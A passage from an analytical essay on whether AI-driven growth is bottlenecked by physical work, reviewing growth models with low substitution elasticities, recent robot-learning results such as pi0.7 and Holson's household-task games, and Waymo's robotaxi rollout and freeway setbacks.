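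The choice of proxy also matters. *The Elasticity of Substitution between Native and Immigrant Labor* (2026), a meta-analysis of 1,091 estimates, puts that elasticity at about 17. This would be a poor proxy for substitution between remote and physical work, because immigrants and natives can often do each other's jobs. To a lesser degree, so can skilled and unskilled workers, since a graduate can carry boxes in a warehouse, which a digital worker can't do. Skill is also only a rough guide to whether a job can be done remotely, because surgeons and electricians are skilled and many call-centre workers have no degree.

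For a lower bound on the elasticity of substitution between remote and physical work, Epoch AI uses the elasticity between food and everything else, which studies often set at about 0.5. This is a sensible example of low substitutability, since people need to eat however many other goods they have. But remote and physical work could be even harder to substitute for each other, and some economists use lower values.

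### Saturation of intelligence

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, model the physical side of the economy in more detail. Their model has a physical sector, which combines workers with machines and buildings, and an intelligence sector, which combines workers with AI. Both sectors contribute to final output, and people work in whichever pays better.

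In Kording and Marinescu's model, an effector is anything that acts on the physical world, such as an arm or the shovel of an excavator. Intelligence helps people use effectors with less waste. Once the waste is gone, more intelligence adds nothing, and output is limited by how much the effectors can do. They call this intelligence saturation.

They set the elasticity of substitution between the two sectors at 0.6. They say that no direct measurement exists, so they use a figure for capital and labour in US manufacturing, reasoning that capital resembles the physical input and labour resembles the intelligent one.

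Kording and Marinescu's baseline numbers imply a ceiling on output, though the paper does not report one. Once AI does all the intelligence tasks and everyone works in the physical sector, adding more AI can multiply output by at most 3.2. Starting from an economy with no automation, output can rise to at most about 18 times its initial level, which is very high for a model in which output levels off. With the same elasticity, Epoch AI's share of 34% would give a ceiling of only 1.87 times.

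The gap comes from the weights and from workers changing jobs. In the baseline, about three-quarters of income goes to intelligence before automation, which by itself allows an eightfold rise. The physical workforce then grows more than fivefold as everybody moves into physical work, which roughly doubles physical output again. Kording and Marinescu chose some of these weights to illustrate a pattern in wages, so 18 isn't a forecast. Still, an elasticity below 1 doesn't guarantee a small effect.

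The main result of Kording and Marinescu's simulations is the pattern of wages. With the stock of AI fixed, wages rise at first because the remaining workers have more intelligence to work with. They fall later, as people crowd into the physical sector and share the same machines. If AI doubles every six months, wages rise throughout and then level off. If σ is 1.33 and AI doubles every two years, wages fall as automation nears completion but can then grow without limit. Most of these runs keep physical capital fixed. Kording and Marinescu expect investment in it to increase as more people work in the physical sector, which would raise the ceiling on wages.

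Their evidence for saturation is suggestive at best. They note that information technology never added more than about one percentage point to annual growth, and that generative AI was saving only 1.4% of US working time in late 2024. But chatbots in 2024 could do few jobs from start to finish, so the small savings might reflect weak AI or slow adoption. They also cite falling research productivity, but this may mean that good ideas are getting harder to find, rather than that there are too few hands to carry them out.

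### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use an even lower elasticity, 0.3. They divide production into many tasks, and in each one a machine can replace a person completely. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so output depends heavily on the scarcest ones, which Jones and Tonetti call weak links.

They derive the same ceiling formula as above for a group of tasks that AI performs at no cost and in unlimited amounts, with the group's share of total costs in place of α. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, so unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2% if σ were 0.5. They then suppose that half of all labour income, or a third of GDP, pays for cognitive work that AI could take over. They calculate that unlimited cognitive work would raise GDP by 18% if σ were 0.3, though the formula gives closer to 19%. The gain is 50% at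 σ = 0.5, and output rises to 3.4 times its starting level at σ = 0.75.

Jones and Tonetti have better evidence for a low σ than Epoch AI has for a high one, but it is still indirect. In their model, σ cannot be higher than the elasticity between capital and labour, and they cite estimates of 0.3 to 0.7 for that elasticity. They also note that computers' share of business income fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, although computing power grew enormously. One would expect the share to fall if computers were a poor substitute for other inputs. But for most of that time, a computer was a tool that needed a person to operate it. A digital worker also does that person's part, so it could be a closer substitute for other kinds of work than a spreadsheet program was.

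They also consider an economy in which AI does 95% of tasks at no cost and people do the rest forever. Their examples of work that may need people for a long time include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. With σ at 0.3, output would rise only about 3.6-fold, and growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks.

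Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use a similar equation, leave 10% of tasks to people, set σ at 0.5 and find that output rises 100-fold. Jones and Tonetti's formula would give only a tenfold rise for the same numbers. The results differ because Erdil and Besiroglu move every freed worker into the remaining tasks, which gives each of those tasks ten times as much labour. They admit that they have no good evidence on how many tasks would be left. If people kept the 66% of tasks that Epoch AI labelled as not remote, the same calculation would give a 2.3-fold rise, the same as the figure above for all desk workers changing jobs.

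Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time. In these simulations new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They run the model with two rates of progress:

- In the first, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they estimate has happened across US private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to just 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, incomes are 13% higher than they would have been without the acceleration.
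- In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points. Growth reaches 6% by 2030 and nearly 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

Infinite income is a sign that the equations no longer describe anything real, but the timing is still informative. Even with machines improving that fast, the explosion takes more than three decades, because the last tasks limit growth until they are automated.

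The rates of progress are much less certain than the algebra. To estimate how many tasks machines took over each decade, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge when each was automated. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, their lower bound for the machines' advantage in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. They describe the paper as preliminary and plan to repeat the exercise.

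### Work that growth can do without

In these models, every task, or at least every broad type of work, is essential. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) drops that assumption and separates bottleneck work from accessory work. Work is a bottleneck if output can grow indefinitely only when the amount of that work increases or its price rises without limit. Accessory work can stay at a fixed amount and a modest price while the rest of the economy keeps growing.

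Restrepo's possible bottlenecks include producing energy, feeding and sheltering people, maintaining infrastructure and delivering goods. His examples of accessory work include fine dining, crafts and live performance. Both lists contain a lot of physical work. Waiting tables, which Binder left out of his core, is probably accessory. A shortage of linemen, however, could stop new data centres from getting power. The lockdowns therefore look even less useful as a test of σ, because much of the physical work that stopped in 2020 was accessory.

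Restrepo's main results depend on the strong premise that AI can eventually do every kind of work given enough computing power, including physical work, because computers can control machines. Computing power here means a bundle of chips and energy. AI then takes over all bottleneck work, output grows at the same rate as computing power, and labour's share of income goes to zero. Wages stay positive but stop growing, since nobody will pay a person more than it costs to have a computer do the same work. Total wages end up higher than before AGI.

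These results are about the very long run. Restrepo estimates that the world's computers perform about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain 10^16 to 10^18. Even at the low end of that range, eight billion brains together perform about 80,000 times as many operations as the computers. Restrepo expects computers to overtake people eventually, since computing could in principle reach 10^54 operations a second. But if machines remain unable to do the physical work that limits output for decades, we can infer little about economic growth in that period from the growth of computing power.

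### Research by digital workers

The ceiling formula holds A, the level of technology, constant. That may be the strongest reason to expect more growth than it predicts, because much research is desk work. Digital researchers could find ways to build a house with half the labour, which would have the same effect as doubling the number of builders. Epoch AI considers even its optimistic scenario conservative in this respect.

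*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2023, revised 2025), a review of growth models, considers what happens if machines take over research while production still needs people. In the standard model it uses, each new idea is harder to find than the last, so technology keeps improving only if research effort keeps growing. On the usual estimate of how much harder ideas become, the long-run growth rate of technology is about a third of the population growth rate. Automating research raises that to a half. If the population grows by 1% a year, technology would improve by 0.5% a year instead of 0.33%.

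The long-run figure does not capture a potentially large earlier surge. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI matched the efficiency of the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, about as many as there are human researchers. The total computing power of Nvidia's chips had been doubling roughly every ten months, so research effort could multiply several times before a shortage of people to build chips held it back. They also allow that the difficulty of finding new ideas may rise more slowly in software and chip design than elsewhere, in which case research alone could produce explosive growth.

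But Trammell and Korinek point out that many improvements come from experience of making and using things, so even a vast number of virtual researchers could run short of new information. Their model also makes a favorable assumption about digital workers, that machines can replace people in all research, including work at the laboratory bench.

### When machines can supply the physical work

The result changes if machines can also provide N. In Trammell and Korinek's simplest case, machines and people are perfect substitutes, so output is just the machines' production plus the people's. Some of that output is used to build more machines, which produce more output, and no scarce input slows this down. The growth rate depends on how many machines a machine can build in a year. Land and minerals could still slow growth, but natural resources account for less than 5% of income, and Trammell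 and Korinek find that even with a 5% share, long-run growth would still be more than ten times as fast.

Machines may not need to do every job for the capital stock to grow rapidly, only all the work of making more machines. But if machines were poor substitutes for people in care homes and restaurants, human labour would still limit consumption of those services, even as factories multiplied.

A shortage of physical workers also gives firms a reason to build robots. In another of Trammell and Korinek's models, firms can invest in ordinary capital or in robots that do a worker's job. Robots become worthwhile once capital per worker is high enough relative to the price of a robot. Erdil and Besiroglu put the US capital stock at $70 trillion and the labour force at 165 million, or about $424,000 per worker. If a third of income goes to capital, the model implies that a robot able to replace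 a worker would be worth building at any price below about $850,000. This estimate ignores repairs, and robots may wear out sooner than buildings, but it suggests that the obstacle today is robots' limited abilities rather than their cost.

The cost of each digital worker affects how fast the economy can grow. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how much an economy that builds digital workers would have to save and invest to grow by more than 30% a year with no improvement in technology. At $15,000 of computing hardware per worker, it would need to invest about 20% of its income, which is ordinary for a rich country. They acknowledge that this leaves out robot bodies. Adding a $30,000 robot for every worker raises the required rate to 43%, and adding a $100,000 robot raises it to 83%. The rate actually needed would be lower, since many workers need no body and one robot could cover several shifts.

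Erdil and Besiroglu consider slow automation of physical tasks one of the more compelling reasons why explosive growth might not happen, but they still think it is unlikely to prevent such growth. When tasks are poor substitutes for one another, automating the last ones adds the most value, so a steady pace of automation produces slow growth at first and very fast growth near the end. They doubt that full automation could come more than 30 or 40 years after AI first has a noticeable effect on the economy. Much of their argument for this limit depends on how quickly computing grows and software improves, so it applies better to a robot's controller than to its body.

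## Laboratory tests of what robots can do

When computers first beat the world's best players at chess and Go, people still had to move the pieces for them. This mismatch is an example of Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), by Physical Intelligence, a company that makes control software for robots, explains it by evolution. Our ancestors handled objects every day but hardly ever did calculus, so people are very good with their hands and have little idea how they do it. Programmers therefore can't write down how to move an arm to scrub a greasy pan, and language models can't learn it from text because nobody posts instructions. The company concludes that the paradox mostly reflects a shortage of data. If that is right, robots should be able to learn manual skills from enough recordings of them.

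### From recordings to movement

Most of the recent progress comes from imitation. An operator controls the robot remotely, often by moving a second robot that it copies, or with a virtual reality headset and hand controllers. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (2025), the roboticist Benjie Holson describes operators repeating an activity of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times. Engineers then train a neural network to mimic the recordings.

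The network is usually a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and written instructions into motor commands. Engineers build it from a model already trained on text and images, so it can recognise a teapot before it has moved one.

Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, published in April 2026, describe one of Physical Intelligence's newest VLAs. It controls a robot in four steps:

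1. A planning model looks at the scene and the overall job, such as cleaning a kitchen, and writes the next step in words, such as opening the fridge door.
2. An image generator draws how the scene should look shortly afterwards, including where the gripper should be. This takes 1.25 seconds, and it makes a new picture whenever the step changes or four seconds have passed.
3. The VLA combines the instruction and the picture with the joint positions and the views from up to four cameras. It then produces 50 motor commands, enough for one second of movement on most of the robots. The calculation takes between 38 and 127 milliseconds.
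4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and the VLA replaces the rest with a new batch based on what the cameras now show.

The planner and image generator are slow, but they run alongside the motor loop, so the arm keeps moving while they work.

Ai and colleagues also label their recordings for speed, quality and mistakes. They can then train on clumsy and failed attempts, because they can prompt the finished model for top quality and no mistakes. As they added poorer recordings, T-shirt folding kept improving in models trained with the labels but could get worse in models trained without them.

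A humanoid also has to stay upright. Helix 02, the software of the humanoid maker Figure, has three layers, according to the newsletter article *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*. One reasons about the task, another connects the sensors to the joints, and the third controls the whole body. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* says the company trained the third layer on more than 1,000 hours of human movement and on practice in simulation, and that this layer replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

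Planners also have to detect whether a step has worked. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a reasoning model for robots released in April, is better at this than its predecessor. The model can also read gauges and sight glasses, which is work that Binder classes as sensing.

### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data, such as making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. It does these about as well as earlier models that engineers had tuned for each task. On unfamiliar tasks, or familiar tasks on an unfamiliar robot, it succeeds 60–80% of the time. They admit that it is hard to tell which tasks are truly unfamiliar, because the training data is so large that it may contain related movements under another label.

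Their most informative test compares the model with people. Physical Intelligence had recorded laundry folding on small, light arms. The researchers then asked π0.7 to fold a T-shirt with two UR5e arms, which are longer, heavier industrial machines for which they had no folding data. It succeeded 80% of the time. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, who had also never folded a shirt with those arms, made three attempts each and succeeded 80.6% of the time. (That percentage doesn't match any whole number of successes out of 30, though it would fit 25 out of 31.)

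The operators made only about 30 attempts, so their true success rate could plausibly be between 63% and 90%. They also had no practice before their first attempt. The result shows that π0.7 can match a skilled person who is new to a machine, but that person would probably be much better after a day of using it.

Ai and colleagues also tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to it, with sequences of three to six instructions for jobs such as tidying things away or cleaning up spills. They describe its success rate as high, and it did much better than two earlier models. Longer unfamiliar jobs, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, were too complex for it to do from a single instruction, but it could do them when a person told it each step. The researchers then trained a planner on those spoken instructions, and the robot did about as well with the planner as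 it had with the person.

Google DeepMind's results vary a good deal with the type of hand. eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2* reports that Google DeepMind's model of that name succeeded 89.6% of the time at precise insertion with a two-fingered gripper, but only 40% on a ziplock bag with a humanlike hand. Its average success rate over five tasks with the humanlike hand was in the mid-forties. Google DeepMind says that work with several fingers "remains challenging" and that its robots still need to move faster.

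In a July model card, Google DeepMind (2026) tested how quickly a smaller model, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, learns to control robots that were not in its original training. More hours of data per task raised its success rate from 6.7% to 53.3% on the SO101 robot and from 24.4% to 75.6% on a robot made by Dexmate. The previous version reached only 6.7% and 33.3%. These percentages are consistent with as few as 15 trials on the first robot and 45 on the second, so small differences mean little, but the improvement over the previous version is unlikely to be due to chance.

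Figure's main demonstration of Helix 02 is a four-minute household task in which a humanoid walks around a room and performs 61 actions without help. That is about four seconds per action, which is respectable for a machine that has to keep its balance. But one successful run can't show how often the robot would fail.

### Holson's household tasks

Holson started his games in 2025 because he was disappointed by the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, where robots competed in sports such as kickboxing. He thought people cared more about chores. He set 15 tasks and timed himself doing each one. To win a medal, a general-purpose robot had to do a task on its own in no more than ten times Holson's time, and the attempt had to be shown in an uncut video at normal speed.

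| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob | Self-closing push door | Self-closing pull door |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt | Turn a sock inside out | Hang up a dress shirt, fixing one sleeve and fastening a button |
| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels | Make a peanut butter sandwich | Find the right key on a ring and turn it in a lock |
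| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks | Use a dog waste bag | Peel an orange without tools |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a wet sponge | Wash peanut butter off the gripper | Wash a greasy pan |

Holson chose tasks he thought existing methods could not do. Robots at the time had little sense of force or touch, could do little with their fingers beyond opening and closing them, and were accurate to perhaps one to three centimetres. He expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more.

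Robots completed most of the 15 tasks within about three months. IHMC Robotics won the first bronze medal in October 2025 by getting a robot through the round-knob door in 18 seconds. In December, Physical Intelligence showed a robot going through the pull door, using a key, washing the pan and doing many of the easier tasks. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* credits the company with completing 11 of the 15. Sunday Robotics' robot rolled the socks.

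Physical Intelligence's robot could not do the dress shirt task because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve, and it broke the rules by using a metal tool to peel the orange. In April 2026, a robot from the Chinese company Xingdong Era peeled one by hand, 35% faster, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026). It also beat Physical Intelligence's times for the key and the sock. The dress shirt is the main task left, and Holson guessed in 2025 that it was three to ten years away. He has since published a harder set of tasks, which Binder says robots have yet to do.

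A robot needs only one good run to win a medal, but Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded 52% of the time on average, and the company says they were often inconsistent. Scientific American quotes Holson's warning that a robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. Even so, the results changed his forecast for useful home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six.

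### Putting a person at the controls

Teleoperation can show whether a robot's failures come from its controller or its body. The UR5e arms are good enough to fold a shirt, since operators succeeded in most of their attempts without practice.

Failure is harder to interpret, because operators usually can't feel what the robot is pressing against and have little control over individual fingers. Binder therefore treats what people can do by teleoperation as a minimum for what the robot's body can do.

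Holson's tasks show how easily even an expert can mistake a control problem for a limit of the robot's body. He thought spreading peanut butter would need force sensors and using a key would need a hand with many fingers. Physical Intelligence's robots did both with cameras and pincer grippers. The body did limit the robot on the dress shirt task, since no controller can get a wide gripper into a narrow sleeve.

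Teleoperation tests the arms and grippers better than the sensors, because an operator standing beside the robot can lean over to see behind a box, while a controller has only the robot's cameras. For work that depends on seeing into awkward places, the operator should therefore work from another room using only the robot's sensors.

### Force, speed and wear

Most of the tasks in these tests are light. Binder notes that collections of teleoperated recordings contain few examples of forceful work or tool use, and he found no humanoids digging or using power tools. Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026) reports that humanoids at the 2026 games in Beijing ran faster than the fastest people but struggled to hammer nails. The Decoder reports that Figure's current humanoid, the Figure 03, can carry 20 kilograms and operate for up to five hours on a charge.

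Binder sees this as a choice by manufacturers, who are designing for homes, where safety matters more than strength. Industrial arms can lift as much as 2,300 kilograms, but they stand on a fixed base. A humanoid that pushes hard has to avoid pushing itself over, and Binder says even a person can push about three times harder when braced against something. He suggests robots could clamp themselves to a heavy wheeled weight, which seems practical on a factory floor but much less so in an attic.

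A slow robot can still pay for itself. A $30,000 robot replacing $30-an-hour labour would earn back its price in six weeks of continuous work at human speed, or about 60 weeks at a tenth of that speed, not counting repairs, power and computing. But it would have to last those 60 weeks, and a test of a few minutes of laundry folding can't show whether it would. It would also take ten robots at that speed to do the work of one person around the clock.

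Reliability matters more in long jobs. A robot that succeeds at each task 90% of the time will complete ten in a row on only 35% of attempts, and one that succeeds 80% of the time will do so on 11%. Failures matter less if the robot notices its mistakes and can try again, which is possible after dropping a sock but not after dropping a windowpane.

Sporting records are little evidence of how well robots can do physical work. In OPB's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026), the roboticist Jonathan Hurst says the real measure of progress is how many hours of valuable work robots do in warehouses and factories without human help. After the 100-metre final in Beijing, one humanoid hit a barrier, and officials had to put out the resulting fire.

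### How much dexterity depends on touch

Rodney Brooks, a robotics pioneer who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues that today's humanoid robots will not learn to be dexterous. Human dexterity relies on a rich sense of touch, with about 17,000 sensors in the skin of the hand, and current training methods don't try to reproduce that sense. He says that no robot hand has yet shown much general dexterity.

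The poor results for humanlike hands in Google DeepMind's tests fit this view, though they could also mean that hands with many joints are harder to control. Holson agrees that touch sensors are expensive, delicate and far less advanced than cameras. Figure has added touch sensors and palm cameras to its newest hands, and says that these let the robot pick out individual pills.

However, cameras can replace touch better than many roboticists expected. Holson told Scientific American that a wrist camera can show how rubber fingertips and objects bend, which lets the model estimate how hard the robot is pressing. When a robot spreads peanut butter, for instance, the camera can show the knife bending and the bread squashing.

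Binder accepts that robot hands are much worse than human ones but thinks most work doesn't need a good hand. People with anaesthetised fingertips grip too hard and fumble quick movements, but can still lift a brimming glass without spilling it. People with permanent numbness learn to guide their hands by eye. Binder also points to amputees who farm and weld with split hooks, and notes that a robot can have a tool mounted directly on its arm instead of holding it.

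These human examples support a narrower claim than Binder's, because a person with numb fingertips still has some sense of force from the muscles and joints, and years of experience from when the fingers worked. The examples do show that people can do a good deal of work without touch, though somewhat more slowly, when they can see what they are doing. They are weaker evidence about work that is hidden from view.

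Binder also replies that employers can remove the need for dexterity. Automatic screwdrivers detect a badly started screw from the resistance, and a robot can squeeze out a bead of sealant instead of a worker pressing a gasket into place. A person usually still feeds these machines and positions the parts, but simple grippers can already do this coarser work.

### Wire harnesses, hidden connectors and old buildings

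A wire harness is the bundle of cables that connects the electrical parts of a car or other machine. Machines can cut, strip, splice and tape the wires, but people still do nearly all the assembly, because no machine can lay out a whole harness. Laboratory robots are only starting to guide single wires into clamps.

The wires bend unpredictably, designs vary, and cheap labour has made automation less worthwhile. Touch doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, since the wires lie in plain view. Robots have learned to fold cloth, which is also floppy, so better training might solve much of the problem with wires. But folding cloth takes less precision, because a shirt can be an inch out and still look fine.

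Brooks's argument is stronger for connectors that the worker can't see. A technician reaching behind a flange finds the socket by feel and knows from a click that the plug is in. A robot's wrist camera doesn't help if the gripper blocks its view, and today's grippers have almost no sense of touch. The 89.6% success rate for precise insertion is therefore weak evidence of how well a robot could plug in a cable behind a cabinet. Binder agrees that automation may lag longest here. Designers of new equipment can add pins that guide a plug into place, but this doesn't help with equipment already installed.

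Repairs in cramped old buildings combine all these difficulties. An electrician may have to squeeze into a crawl space, brace against a joist, pull a stiff cable and join wires behind a box, where the layout doesn't match any drawing. AI could help with the diagnosis. No one knows whether any current robot body could do the rest. A skilled electrician could test this by teleoperating one through a day of real repairs.

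Binder guesses that a few percent of the work needed for physical production is beyond today's robots, and that they could do a larger share only awkwardly. He hasn't checked this task by task, as he acknowledges for construction. His estimate is plausible for new factories built around machines, but probably too low for today's economy, where many more people repair things that weren't designed for robots to work on.

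### The shortage of training data

Language models learned from an enormous amount of text that people had already written, but nobody had been recording the movements and forces of manual work. Physical Intelligence needed less than nine hours of new data for most of Holson's tasks, but only because it had already trained its model on a large collection of robot recordings. A version without that training failed at every task.

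If Epoch AI's labels are right, about 12,400 of O*NET's tasks can't be done remotely. At nine hours per task, 56 operators could record demonstrations of all of them in a year. But Holson says that each step towards working in more varied conditions seems to need about ten times as much data. Two such steps would require 5,600 operators for a year, costing around $340 million at $30 an hour. This estimate is very rough and probably much too low, because repairing a circuit is a far broader task than turning a key, and many tasks need robot bodies that don't exist yet. Still, large AI companies could afford many times that amount.

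Researchers are also trying several ways to get data without so many operators.

**Simulation.** A simulated robot can practise far faster than a real one and never breaks. Figure used simulation to train its balance controller, but simulated physics is still too inaccurate for many tasks that involve handling objects. Improving simulators mostly takes programming and physics, so digital workers could contribute long before they can do every remote job.

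Video of people at work is easy to collect, especially with head-mounted cameras. Physical Intelligence has found that robot models start to benefit from such video once their earlier training covers enough different scenes, tasks and robots. Ai and colleagues included it in π0.7's training. But video doesn't record how hard a person is gripping, so it is likely to help least with work that depends most on touch.

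Robots can also learn from their own attempts. When Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 without recordings of earlier models at work, it did worse on all four tasks they checked. Binder thinks hand skills suit this approach because a grasp takes only a second or two, so a fleet can make a vast number of attempts. More robots in use would produce more data, which would make robots more useful, but someone has to buy the first ones while they are still unreliable.

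The variety of training data matters as well as the quantity. Removing the most varied fifth of the robot data hurt π0.7's performance on unfamiliar tasks much more than removing a random fifth. A thousand more hours of T-shirt folding would therefore do little to help train a robot electrician. The UR5e test showed that skills can also transfer between machines, so a company could record demonstrations on cheap, light arms and use them to train heavy ones.

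### Robots run by remote workers

AGI could by definition run a robot, but it is less clear whether an AI that could do only today's remote jobs, such as accounting and software development, could too.

Large models are too slow to send a motor command 50 times a second, but in current systems a smaller model handles the movement and needs a new instruction only every few seconds. A digital worker could take the place of the person who talked π0.7 through using an air fryer, and could then use its own instructions to train a planner for next time. It wouldn't need to be near the robot. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 to cope with delays of up to 240 milliseconds, and in October 2026 Physical Intelligence began offering to run its models in the cloud for customers' robots. The company mentions that at least one customer already has a remote team that steps in when needed, and a capable digital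 worker might take over that job early.

Spoken coaching works only if the smaller model already has the basic skills. Earlier Physical Intelligence models did very badly on the same kitchen tasks, even with coaching of the same quality. To teach a robot a new movement, the AI would have to control the arm itself or arrange for the robot to learn by trial and error. People can become passable at operating a machine within hours, according to Binder, but they start with a lifetime of handling objects. An AI trained mainly on text and computer work might need far more practice, although once one copy had learned the skill, the others could have it too.

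An AI able to do nearly all of today's remote jobs could probably soon run robots for light work done in plain view, where some mistakes are acceptable. Greater intelligence would help it plan a repair behind a cabinet, but the robot's gripper still couldn't feel a plug there.

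## What deployed robots and driverless vehicles show

A robot that succeeds in laboratory tests still has to last long enough to pay for itself and satisfy the regulators where it will work. Machines already in commercial use give some idea of how long this takes. The best documented is the robotaxi, a car that carries paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Driving is what Binder calls machine operation, so it ought to be among the easier physical jobs to automate.

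### Waymo from 2009 to 2026

Google began developing driverless cars in January 2009 and renamed the project Waymo in 2016. Waymo first offered rides without a safety driver to the public in October 2020, in Phoenix, almost 12 years after the work began. Ridership then stayed small for several years. Contrary Research puts it at under 1 million trips in 2023 and 4 million in 2024. Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) reports more than 14 million trips in 2025.

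| Date | Vehicles | Metropolitan areas | Paid rides a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | over 1,500 | 4 | over 250,000 |
| February 2026 | 3,000 | 6 | over 400,000 |
| March 2026 | about 3,000 | 10 | 500,000 |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | 15 | over 500,000 |

The November fleet count comes from a recall of every driverless car Waymo has, reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

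Waymo was providing 50,000 rides a week in May 2024, according to Oh's *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. The number grew fivefold in the next 11 months and doubled in the 11 months after that. The company has not published a higher figure since March 2026. FutureSearch, a forecasting site, estimates that the number in November was between 550,000 and 700,000, because the cars were driving many more miles. Waymo had expected to reach a million by the end of the year, but FutureSearch considers that highly improbable.

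Carmakers were evidently willing to supply far more vehicles than Waymo could use, so a shortage of cars doesn't explain the slow start. In 2018 Waymo's partners announced that Waymo would take up to 20,000 Jaguars and 62,000 Chrysler minivans. It ended up ordering 3,500 of the Jaguars and had retired all its minivans by March 2023.

Putting the software into a new car is also quick. Waymo's *Scaling our fleet through U.S. manufacturing* (2025) reports that cars for the Phoenix fleet drive themselves out of its Arizona factory and can pick up passengers less than 30 minutes later. Cars for other cities can start within hours of reaching the depot. Waymo has expanded fairly slowly even though it could copy skills overnight throughout that time, as one would expect with digital workers.

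Claims Journal (2026) reports that Waymo can sometimes go from mapping a city to offering paid rides within months, but that progress is much slower where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis. New York's governor withdrew a proposal to allow commercial robotaxi services outside New York City because it lacked support in the legislature, and Waymo's permit to test in the city expired in March 2026. Better driving would not have made much difference in New York, since some of the opposition came from people worried about taxi drivers' jobs.

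### Help from people at a distance

When a Waymo car is unsure what to do, it can ask a person. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says these remote agents answer specific questions and do not steer, and that the car can reject their advice. In February 2026 about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars.

Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies how often their remote staff help vehicles, and all seven declined to answer (*Remote Back Seat Operators*). California's regulator does publish figures, which Hubbard (2026) analyses in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Between July and September 2026, Waymo's remote team helped stopped cars 161,824 times in the state, or about four times per 100 rides and once every 206 miles. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter.

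If cars needed help at the same rate in February, when they were driving 4 million miles a week, they would have stopped about 20,000 times a week, or fewer than two times an hour for each agent on duty. The agents may therefore have had time to spare, although they have other duties and requests can come in bursts, as when a power cut left robotaxis stranded in San Francisco. Either way, Waymo has replaced nearly all the labour of driving. People still have to be at the depot to charge, clean and repair the cars.

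Remote assistance is also a small example of physical work moving abroad. About half of Waymo's agents are in the Philippines. Their median delay is 250 milliseconds each way, compared with 150 for agents in the United States. The delay matters little when agents answer questions, but it would matter a good deal if they were steering. Tesla lets its remote operators drive a car themselves, at up to 10 miles an hour.

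A digital worker could presumably take over answering the requests for help that cars send, but it would have to be better than the car at the situations that are difficult for the car. People also make mistakes in these situations. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a request for help. The human agent incorrectly replied that the bus's signals were off, and the car drove past the bus.

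### Freeways, school buses and empty cars

Waymo had been aiming to drive on freeways since 2009 and began carrying passengers on them in November 2025. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Six months after the launch, Waymo stopped the freeway service because its cars had been driving into closed construction zones. It recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June, changed the software and began returning to freeways at the end of July.

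On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into another construction zone near San Francisco. The next day, one tried to overtake highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing the traffic. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and the company also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

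Waymo updated its software late in 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, but federal investigators say most of the violations they know of came after that update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The company also paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

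These cars have a very good overall safety record. Waymo reports that over 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found an 81% reduction in crashes causing injury or death between 2021 and 2024, although some of the difference arises because robotaxis often have nobody on board to be hurt. California imposed its ban despite this record because, near people working on the road, the cars kept making a mistake that a human driver would rarely make.

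It's hard to tell how many passengers Waymo has lost because of the freeway problems. Hubbard calculates that its rides in California fell to about 288,000 a week in July and August, 9% below June, then rose to a record 357,000 in September after freeways began to reopen. He thinks the freeway pause may explain the dip, but summer demand may have been weak anyway.

Despite the extra cars, Waymo's rides in California fell 3% in the third quarter, while its mileage rose 18%. The share of miles driven without a rider rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. Hubbard's possible explanations include a fleet that had outgrown demand, preparation for new territory, and inefficient use of cars while freeways were only partly open. If the fleet had outgrown demand, building cars faster would have added mostly empty ones.

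### Warehouses and mines

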